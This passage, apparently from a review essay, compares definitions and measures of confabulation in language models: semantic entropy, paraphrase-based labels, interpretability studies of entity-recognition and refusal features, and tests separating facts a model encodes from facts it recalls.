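Under this definition, a model can confabulate without believing its answer. The definition keeps only the idea of a gap from the clinical concept, since Farquhar and colleagues attribute arbitrary answers to "a lack of LLM knowledge". Their own example fits this explanation poorly, because a model that gives the right mutation on some runs may well have the fact in its weights.

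### Measuring how much the meaning varies

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Semantic entropy measures the spread over the meanings of a model's possible answers, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as one answer. Entropy computed over exact wordings would count them as three, and differences in phrasing would be measured as uncertainty about the capital.

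The software first samples ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. It then groups two answers together if a second language model judges that, given the question, each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?", although "Paris" implies nothing without the question. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

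The last step is to calculate

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. In the standard version, p(c) comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of the answers that fall in each group. It needs only the text, so it works on models whose developers don't reveal probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

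Suppose that ten answers about someone's birthday name 3 July six times, 15 June three times and 1 January once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in nats, the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible score for ten answers. If all ten answers name the same wrong date, there is one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. Ten identical right answers also score 0.

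The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so the score would still be 0.90 if 15 June happened to be the person's birthday. Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, but they measure only whether it is arbitrary. In this respect their measure is closer to Hirstein's epistemic concept of confabulation, which also covers lucky guesses.

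The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when BSkyB's digital television service launched, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and classed a correct answer as a confabulation.

### How well it predicted errors in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the source passages supplied with some questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. For each question they also took one answer at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and checked whether high semantic entropy predicted that this answer was wrong.

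They scored the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

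Longer texts needed an extra step because a model asked twice for a biography may begin with the person's family in one and their career in the other, a difference unrelated to uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. The entropy predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true.

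These scores are for predicting all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that the definition excludes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat them as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, because their measure beat the trained classifier, which can detect other kinds too. That inference depends on the classifier being good, and later classifiers have done much better.

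### How it stands in 2025 and 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting false output under the same conditions, with newer Llama and Qwen models. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model, while SAPLMA, a probe of the model's internal activity, reached 0.74 to 0.81. The gap was wider for long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), where semantic entropy scored 0.71 and 0.68 on two Llama models and a simple probe scored 0.87 and 0.89.

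The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten, and they trained each probe on questions from the same dataset as the test. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage when nobody has labelled answers of the relevant kind. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Denis Janiak and colleagues re-marked answers using a language model as judge instead of a common method that counts overlapping words. The apparent performance of some detectors fell sharply, while semantic entropy remained relatively stable, averaging 0.760 on a Llama model and 0.712 on a Mistral one. But they also found that crude rules based on the length of an answer could rival it.

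Consistent errors are a more serious problem for semantic entropy. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same across all fifteen extra samples. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Scores can fall below 0.5, which is chance level, because the repeated errors have an entropy near zero, while some right answers vary a little and so look less reliable. Probes scored 0.69 to 0.86 on the repeated errors, and adding a second model's internal activity improved detection further, since different models rarely repeat the same mistake.

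*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness with questions about popular misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored only 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues never promised to catch such errors, but these errors matter more as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors.

Writing out intermediate reasoning before answering also seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent for the smaller model.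 The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the errors that remained are harder to catch with methods that rely on disagreement between answers.

Researchers still build on semantic entropy. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) keeps the 2024 sense of "confabulation" but lets an answer belong partly to several groups, because the original grouping can depend on the order of the answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the spread of meanings with the probabilities of individual tokens, but still lists consistently confident errors as difficult to identify. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), which also adopts the 2024 sense, adds that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause.

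### Wrong however one asks

Kim and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing any doubt, and divide these by whether the right answer can be drawn out in some other way. They begin with a question that the model gets wrong in its original wording. They then ask it again in up to thirty paraphrases, with several different instructions and five sampling settings, none of which adds information. The question gets one of three labels:

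- It is a semantic illusion if at least one of these attempts produces the right answer.
- It is an expressed uncertainty if no attempt produces the right answer and at least one produces a response such as "I don't know".
- It is a confabulation if every attempt produces a wrong answer and none expresses uncertainty.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from the Moses question, which the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981. Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo found in 1988 that people notice the switch from Noah to Moses more often if the sentence draws attention to the name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark." People have the information, and the wording affects whether they use it. De Boer and colleagues had given the same question as an example of ChatGPT confabulating, but Kim and colleagues treat it as a typical example of an error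 that isn't a confabulation.

The parallel is loose, because the Moses question contains a false premise, while Kim and colleagues mostly use the label for ordinary trivia questions. But the test still applies. If a model answers correctly under some equivalent wording, it has the relevant information in a usable form.

Kim and colleagues hypothesise that in confabulations the information is absent or out of reach, and they compare this to a patient's missing memories. The label can't establish this, because an untried paraphrase might still succeed where the others failed. Trying more paraphrases can therefore relabel a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so they treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on the number of facts the model can't reach. They found that the labels become fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

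More attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. Suppose a model has no information about a fact and has an independent 5 percent chance of guessing it under each wording. The chance of at least one hit is 40 percent after ten wordings and 79 percent after thirty. The error would then count as a semantic illusion, although the model had nothing to retrieve. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases don't make the right answer more probable, which rules out hints but doesn't rule out lucky guesses. One model answered its median semantic illusion correctly on 13 percent of the thirty paraphrases, and the other on 17 percent. Guessing a birthday would succeed far less often, but guessing on a question with six to eight plausible answers would succeed at about that rate.

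### What happens when the instructions allow "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues used two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and questions from two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had no documents to consult. The researchers labelled the errors twice. In one version, all the instructions demanded a short answer and nothing else. In the other, they added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know." With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows:

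| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The invitation hardly affects the share of semantic illusions, but it removes almost all of the confabulations. Most of the first-row errors that looked like stubborn false claims came from questions on which the model would express doubt if the instructions allowed it. This resembles forced confabulation in people, where an interviewer insists on an answer. It also means the size of the problem depends heavily on what the model is permitted to say.

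Kim and colleagues' labels describe a model's behaviour over many attempts, but a user usually sees only one. A single "I don't know" under any of the conditions is enough for the expressed uncertainty label, even if the model answered the original question with a confident falsehood. A user who typed only that question would have received what Kim and colleagues call a hallucination.

This affects Kim and colleagues' criticism of existing detectors. They ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The detectors based on uncertainty estimates gave expressed uncertainty the highest average score, 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because their definition of hallucination excludes expressed uncertainty. But when the original answer was confidently wrong, a user would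 want a high score.

### Which errors the methods could correct

The difference between confabulations and semantic illusions is clearest in the attempts at correction. Kim and colleagues looked separately at seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty, and counted how many of the errors they detected they also put right:

| Instructions | Confabulations corrected | Semantic illusions corrected |
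|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.9% | 29.5% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 2.2% | 30.4% |

Kim and colleagues say they used the paraphrases only to assign labels, and gave the methods the original question without the paraphrases or labels. This is their reply to the possible objection that the result is circular because a confabulation is defined as an error that rewording doesn't fix. The gap also appears with methods that involve no paraphrasing, such as those that alter the model's internal activity or the way it chooses tokens.

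This only partly answers the objection. A question is labeled a "confabulation" because the model has already failed on it many times, including under different sampling settings. Any method that tries to get the right answer from the same weights is another attempt at questions selected for repeated failure, so it will probably do badly even if it uses a different technique.

The results for methods that bring in outside information are more informative, because the definition doesn't imply that these methods should fail. They were the only ones to correct a substantial share of confabulations, about 20 percent. They did better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, even though they are meant to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added information often doesn't include the missing fact. That seems plausible, since a fact that a model never gets right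 may be obscure, and so harder to look up.

Methods that estimated uncertainty from the words of an answer were worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no words of doubt. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used the model's internal activity were best at detecting confabulations and corrected the most of them. They also detected confabulations more easily than semantic illusions. The groups were small, with four internal methods and two verbal ones, and one method belonged to both. But Tan and colleagues found the same advantage for internal signals on repeated errors, with different models and a different definition, so the result probably isn't due to how the methods were grouped.

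### The same errors under two definitions

The two definitions sort three simple cases as follows. In each, the model's first answer is wrong, the model never expresses doubt, and rewording the question gives the same pattern of answers as repeating it.

| Pattern of answers | Example | Semantic entropy | 2024: wrong and arbitrary | 2026: wrong however one asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right | The right target for sotorasib on some runs and a wrong one on others | Above 0 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
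| Always wrong, with varying answers | A different wrong birthday each time | Above 0 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong, with the same answer | A misconception from the training data | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Only the invented birthdays count as confabulation under both definitions. They are also the closest case to the clinical idea, because the variety of answers suggests that the model has no information to draw on. Neither definition is limited to filling gaps. The 2024 definition also includes errors where the model may have the right information, and the 2026 definition includes errors where it has the wrong information, which de Boer and colleagues would attribute to the model being misinformed.

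Repeating a question and rewording it can also give different results. A model might answer "two" to the Moses question ten times out of ten, giving a semantic entropy of 0, and then answer correctly when the question emphasizes the name. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues would call this error a confabulation, the former because it isn't arbitrary and the latter because the model can give the right answer.

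The conflict can easily mislead someone choosing a tool. The 2024 paper recommends sampling several answers and comparing their meanings to detect confabulations. In the 2026 experiments, methods that compare meanings were best at correcting semantic illusions, while internal signals were the better guide to confabulations. Both findings can be true, but a developer who combined the 2024 paper's advice with the 2026 paper's definition would be looking for consistent errors with a measure that gives them a score of zero.

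### Asking a person to confabulate

*ReFACT* (2025) uses "confabulation" differently, for correct scientific answers that a language model was instructed to corrupt by reversing a statement or swapping one term for another. The results are fluent and false, but the model did not produce them to fill a gap in its knowledge.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, defines confabulation by where a sentence encoder places an answer. The encoder is a network that turns each text into a point on a many-dimensional sphere, and it is trained to place texts with related content close together. For any question, Marín imagines a "plausibility region" containing the answers that share the vocabulary, names and sentence structure of a correct one. A confabulation falls outside this region, as when an answer invents an institution or a biological mechanism. The wrong answer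 "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital falls inside it, so he classes it as a factual error. The definition does not consider whether the model would repeat or correct the answer if the question were reworded.

To get test material, he applied a clinical procedure called provoked confabulation to a person. He chose questions with a single right answer, prepared correct responses from reliable sources, and had one English speaker without expertise in the subjects answer from memory. He matched the lengths of each pair of responses to within 20 percent. The speaker produced all 212 false answers, on subjects from medicine and law to programming. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, a confabulator might say it corrects the folding of proteins, but it cuts DNA.

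He had good reason to use a person. Many test collections, including HaluEval, contain falsehoods that a language model wrote on request, and a detector may learn to recognise the style of that writing instead of the falsehood. He tested this by measuring how often an encoder placed the correct answer closer to the question than the false one. Chance would give 50 percent. Across four encoders, the rate was 88 to 97 percent on HaluEval and only 69 to 78 percent on the human answers. When he asked a Claude model to write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, the rate was 73 to 76 percent. So the human answers were about as hard to detect as Claude's, and HaluEval looks like an unusually easy test.

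Some of the human answers don't fit his own definition of confabulation, though. A false description of the tax rules for a retirement account, for example, uses the same vocabulary as the right answer and is very close to it on the map. By his definition, such answers should be factual errors, but he calls them confabulations because of how the person produced them. The person who wrote the answers also presumably knew they were guesses, unlike a patient who believes what she says. And the detection rate comes from comparing each false answer with the correct one, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

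## Confabulation as a failure to check what is known

A gap in memory doesn't by itself make a person confabulate. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of patients with damage to either of two connected brain regions. Patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides can't recall past events in any detail, and may be unable to picture a single scene from their lives. They get some facts wrong, but McCormick and colleagues know of no equivalent of confabulation among them. Confabulation is linked to damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In one study, patients with damage there could describe a moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people.

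Some clinical theories explain this contrast by separating retrieving a memory from monitoring, which is checking whether the memory is right. Everyone sometimes recalls something false or out of date. Usually a rapid, unconscious sense that the memory is wrong, or a slower, more deliberate review, stops them from saying it. On these theories, a patient confabulates when she retrieves a faulty memory and the check fails. That would also explain her confidence, since a working check would have made her doubt the memory.

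An older theory holds that patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* rejects it because patients don't confabulate about everything they have forgotten. For example, they don't invent an answer when asked what they did on 13 March 1985. That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that Korsakoff patients confabulate mainly about their own past or when they ought to answer "I don't know". *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* suggests a compromise, in which gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations but not for the kind that patients act on. The patients who act on their confabulations also don't seem to be worse at planning and reasoning in general, since they did no worse on tests of those abilities than equally forgetful patients who didn't confabulate.

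Patients may also retain the check after a brain injury but not use it. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes a clinical trial in which patients confabulated less after treatment and expressed little certainty about the few confabulations that remained. The researchers argue that a damaged process could not have recovered within three weeks, so the patients must have started using one that was still largely intact.

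Monitoring theory predicts that a language model has an internal signal that tracks whether it has the information to answer, separate from whatever produces the answer. Changing that signal should make the model answer or decline without adding or removing any facts. The theory also predicts that some false answers occur when the signal is wrong or has too little effect.

### Features for known and unknown names

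*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a signal of roughly this kind in Google's open Gemma 2 models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They then looked for features that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't.

To sort the names, they asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then scored every feature by its activity on the last token of each name:

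separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature that was active on 90 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. For "known" features, the researchers reversed the subtraction. To find a general feature, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for basketball players. The selected "unknown" feature in the smaller model was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Its "known" counterpart was active on the real names and titles.

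They asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names in each category. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

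The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training used a recognition signal the model already had.

This signal affects how the model searches for an answer as well as whether it gives one. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text, and some carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature on a familiar name, the heads attended less to that name too. The monitoring process that clinicians describe, by contrast, judges a memory that retrieval has already produced.

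### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a similar signal leads to an answer or a refusal. They started with the question of which sport Michael Batkin plays. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them and produced the apology. The "can't answer" features respond to the chat format itself, so they seem to be active by default for any question a user asks. "Unknown name" features strengthen them, and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

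Asking the same question about Michael Jordan turned the default off. Features specific to Jordan activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features and left them weak or inactive. The model answered "Basketball".

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Neither intervention added facts about Batkin or removed facts about Jordan, so the results fit the prediction that answering depends on a signal separate from the facts.

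Other results fit the proposed circuit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features during the Jordan question did not make the model decline to answer, although the circuit suggests it might. The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity, so the features may affect the output less in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

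### What went wrong with Karpathy

The circuit partly explains the false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. With Josh Batson's name, none of the "known answer" features were active, and switching them on made the model invent a paper for him.

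So Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the default, even though the model didn't produce the title of anything he wrote. Anthropic calls this a "misfire" of the circuit, after which the model "proceeds to confabulate". Anthropic adds in its summary that misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite describe the Karpathy case, since the model evidently had information linking him to deep learning. Otherwise it would not have guessed such a suitable paper.

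The misfire explains why the model answered, but not why it gave the wrong title. The weights may contain the title of a paper Karpathy did write, but these experiments didn't test for that. They also found no step at which the model compares the ImageNet paper with its list of authors. The features respond to Karpathy's name before the model has produced a title. In the clinical theory, a particular false memory gets past a check, whereas here the model answered because the subject was familiar, and nothing seems to have checked the title.

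### Recognising a name without declining to answer

Later work shows a model can have a recognition signal and still answer everything. Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. In every model family, a probe of a model's internal activity before it answered could tell real names from invented ones. In models with extra training on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with a name's popularity on Polish Wikipedia. Further Polish training raised the correlation between score and popularity from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model, which suggests the signal reflects how much the model has read about a name.

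Yet only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions without intervention. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, though only 16 percent of its answers were correct even for the most popular tenth of the names. In a separate test on an earlier set of names, Brzezinka changed how often Gemma refused by adjusting the familiarity signal. Subtracting the signal raised refusals for well-known names from 24 to 100 percent, and adding it lowered refusals for unknown names from 73 percent to zero. Recognising a name and declining to answer therefore seem to be separate, and post-training may or may not connect them.

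A model can also respond that it doesn't know when it has the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when instructed to act as a preschool student, responded that it didn't know the square root of 27. Without that instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. The role had increased the activity of "I don't know" features, so activity in these features doesn't by itself show that a fact is missing.

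Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined what these interventions control. He first checked whether probes were only detecting clues in the question. They could have been, because all 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. He compared each probe with classifiers given only the question or basic facts about it. The model's internal activity still improved predictions of whether it would decline or give a wrong answer, by 7 percentage points for Qwen and 16 for Gemma 2 2B. The improvement for Llama 3.2 3B was too small to distinguish from noise on these questions, though much larger on two other sets.

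He then changed Qwen's internal activity just before its first word. Pushing it in one direction could make every response open like a refusal, usually with "As", but only about a third went on to decline, and the rest answered anyway. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening words worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers unchanged. Kazei concludes that this direction controls how the response opens, not the facts behind it.

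That is good evidence for the separation monitoring theory predicts, but it shows that the control can be shallow. He also did not find a concentrated feature for confabulation in Qwen. False answers seem to come from the model's ordinary answering process, which runs even when the model lacks the fact. If so, Qwen answers by default, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines by default.

### Signals that arrive too late

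Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families on questions that have no definite answer, or whose answer is missing from the accompanying text. They measured each model's preference just before its first word:

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

Here z is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. The formula compares the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin something like "I don't know". In one of their examples, the question was unanswerable, but the model answered it. Δ was 3.25, which made the answer token about 26 times as probable as the other (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

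On average, Δ was lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models carried information about the difference. But Δ still favoured answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. To find the source of this preference, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They pushed all the gates towards open, then towards shut, and identified the components whose gates resisted. These made up about 5 percent of the network in a typical model. Components that favoured answering tended to act earlier, while those that favoured declining acted mainly towards the end, often too weakly to reverse the preference that had built up.

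Moderately amplifying the late components made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (20 percent, down from 30) but also decline more answerable ones (about 42 percent, up from 32).

Nguyen and colleagues are partly right to call the problem a failure of control, not of knowledge. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and declining 81 percent of the time, 12 points better than the models' own preferences. The models were therefore failing to use some of the information they had, like the patients whose checking process had survived but was not being used. But the classifier still got almost a fifth of the questions wrong, so the information itself is limited. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the Karpathy answer.

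### Errors about familiar subjects

A recognition signal should be least useful when a model makes a mistake about something familiar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers do on average, they classed it as "associated", and otherwise as "unassociated". A model that claims Barack Obama was born in Chicago, for example, may be drawing on a strong association between the two. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false. He taught there.)

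Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct answers. This is partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined these errors, but the similarity also appeared when they altered activity that the definition doesn't involve. Existing detectors did far worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones. Training taught the model to decline 82 percent of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33 percent of those that had led to associated ones.

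Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Associated errors made up 14 percent of Llama's answers about the most popular third of subjects, compared with 1 percent for the least popular. The Karpathy answer looks like an associated error, though nobody has run this test on it. If it is one, a more accurate recognition signal might not help, because the model correctly treated Karpathy as familiar.

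### How far the likeness to human monitoring goes

The best parallel is between the two groups of patients and the model's responses to the two researchers' names. People with hippocampal damage have large gaps in memory but don't confabulate, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had no reliable information about Batson and declined to answer. With Karpathy, the model also lacked reliable information, but it failed to hold back and gave a false answer. The evidence from models is stronger in one way, because an experimenter can switch a feature on and off in the same model with the same question, whereas brain injuries are imprecise and often cut connections to other regions.

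The errors that patients and language models make are less alike. McCormick and colleagues describe a memory test in which people study a list of related words, such as "hill", "valley" and "range". Healthy people often wrongly remember seeing "mountain". Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage make this mistake significantly less often, yet those who confabulate will accept highly implausible statements about their own lives. When a language model credits a famous deep learning paper to the wrong famous deep learning researcher, its error is closer to the healthy person's mistake.

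The timing also differs. Most of the signals described here appear before the model has produced any of its answer, like a person's sense, on hearing a question, that she probably knows the answer. Monitoring in the clinical theory acts later, on a specific memory. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) may have found something closer to that. When a model has the relevant information, signals of whether its answer is true depend mostly on how information flows from the question to the answer, but when it lacks the information, they depend more on the generated answer itself. A signal that depends on the generated answer could help check that particular answer, if the model used it to stop or correct itself.

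The researchers made these findings without needing the clinical theory. Ferrando and colleagues built on earlier studies of how models recall facts and refuse harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues reasoned that a base model guesses by default and that post-training reduces this, so they expected a circuit that suppresses guessing. Kazei cites Smith and colleagues for his preference for the word "confabulation", but his methods come from the same research on refusals. The clinical theory might be more useful for an experiment that these studies leave out. Researchers could place a false title in the model's answer, as if the model had just written it, and look for later activity that causes the model to retract it.

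## Memory failures: facts never learned, facts not recalled, and text lost from the context

The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku did not establish whether its weights contain the title of any paper by Karpathy. Psychologists face the same uncertainty when a person can't produce a name, because the person may have forgotten it permanently or may recall it an hour later.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished between information that is available, meaning it is somewhere in a person's memory, and information that is accessible, meaning the person can retrieve it in the circumstances. They argued that an experimenter can tell the two apart only by treating all participants alike until the moment of recall and then varying the help they get.

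In their experiment, 929 high-school students in the Toronto area each heard a list of words once. A category name came before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students then wrote down the words they remembered, half of them on sheets that listed the category names. The names helped most with a list of 48 words from 48 categories, where they raised average recall from about 16 words to about 36. When the other half later got the category names too, they recalled more words from eight of the nine lists. They had not heard the words again, so the extra words must have been in memory during the first test.

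Tulving and Pearlstone also checked whether category names helped students guess. On one 24-word list, students given the category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average, correct or not, than students without them. Based on how often people name the listed words when they hear the category, guessing would have made only about 0.16 of the 3.1 correct, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

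A cue can show that a word was still available in memory, but failure to recall the word doesn't show that it is gone, because a better cue might have retrieved it. Recognition is a weaker test of availability. Koriat (2000) points out that a person who can't recall an acquaintance's name may still pick it out of a list, but Tulving and Pearlstone were wary of comparing recall with recognition because the list supplies the word itself.

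### One fact through the test

Calderon and colleagues built a similar test for language models from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links a subject to an object that the article mentions after it. For example, in "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk", Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk is the object.

To test whether a model encodes the fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to just before the object, typically about a hundred words, and ask it to continue. In a second version, they replace the last sentence with a question. To test whether the model knows the fact, they remove the article and ask four short questions. The answer to the two direct questions is the club, and the answer to the two reverse questions is the band.

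The model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

An answer too vague to mark, such as "in Manchester", counts as neither. The two definitions are then:

- The model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for some q among the two encoding tasks.
- The model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all q among the four questions.

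Calderon and colleagues distinguish "some" from "all" deliberately. They reason that reproducing a fact in one context is enough to show that the weights store it, but a model that knows a fact should be able to answer however someone asks.

Suppose a model continues the Oasis article correctly seven times out of eight. Its grade is 0.875, so it encodes the fact. When asked where Oasis first played, it gets six answers right and two wrong with one wording of the question, for a grade of 0.75. With the other wording, it gets five right, one wrong and two too vague, for a grade of 0.83. When asked which band first played at the Boardwalk, it names Oasis once in eight attempts with one wording and never with the other. By this definition the model doesn't know the fact, even though it usually answers correctly when asked where Oasis first played.

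The researchers then repeat the four questions and let the model write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which they call thinking. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the model doesn't encode the fact and doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
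- **Recall with thinking:** the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails the encoding tasks but answers correctly with thinking. It may have worked out the answer, or the encoding tasks may have missed a stored fact.

If the model in the example passes all four questions with thinking, the Oasis fact moves from recall failure to recall with thinking.

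### Full shelves in large models

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on 13 models, which took more than four million answers. These are the percentages of facts in each profile for five of them:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
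| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95 and 98 percent of the facts, respectively. When they answered without thinking first, there were many facts they had encoded but failed to recall, amounting to 34 percent of all the facts for GPT-5 and 26 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem in the strongest models is recalling facts rather than encoding them.

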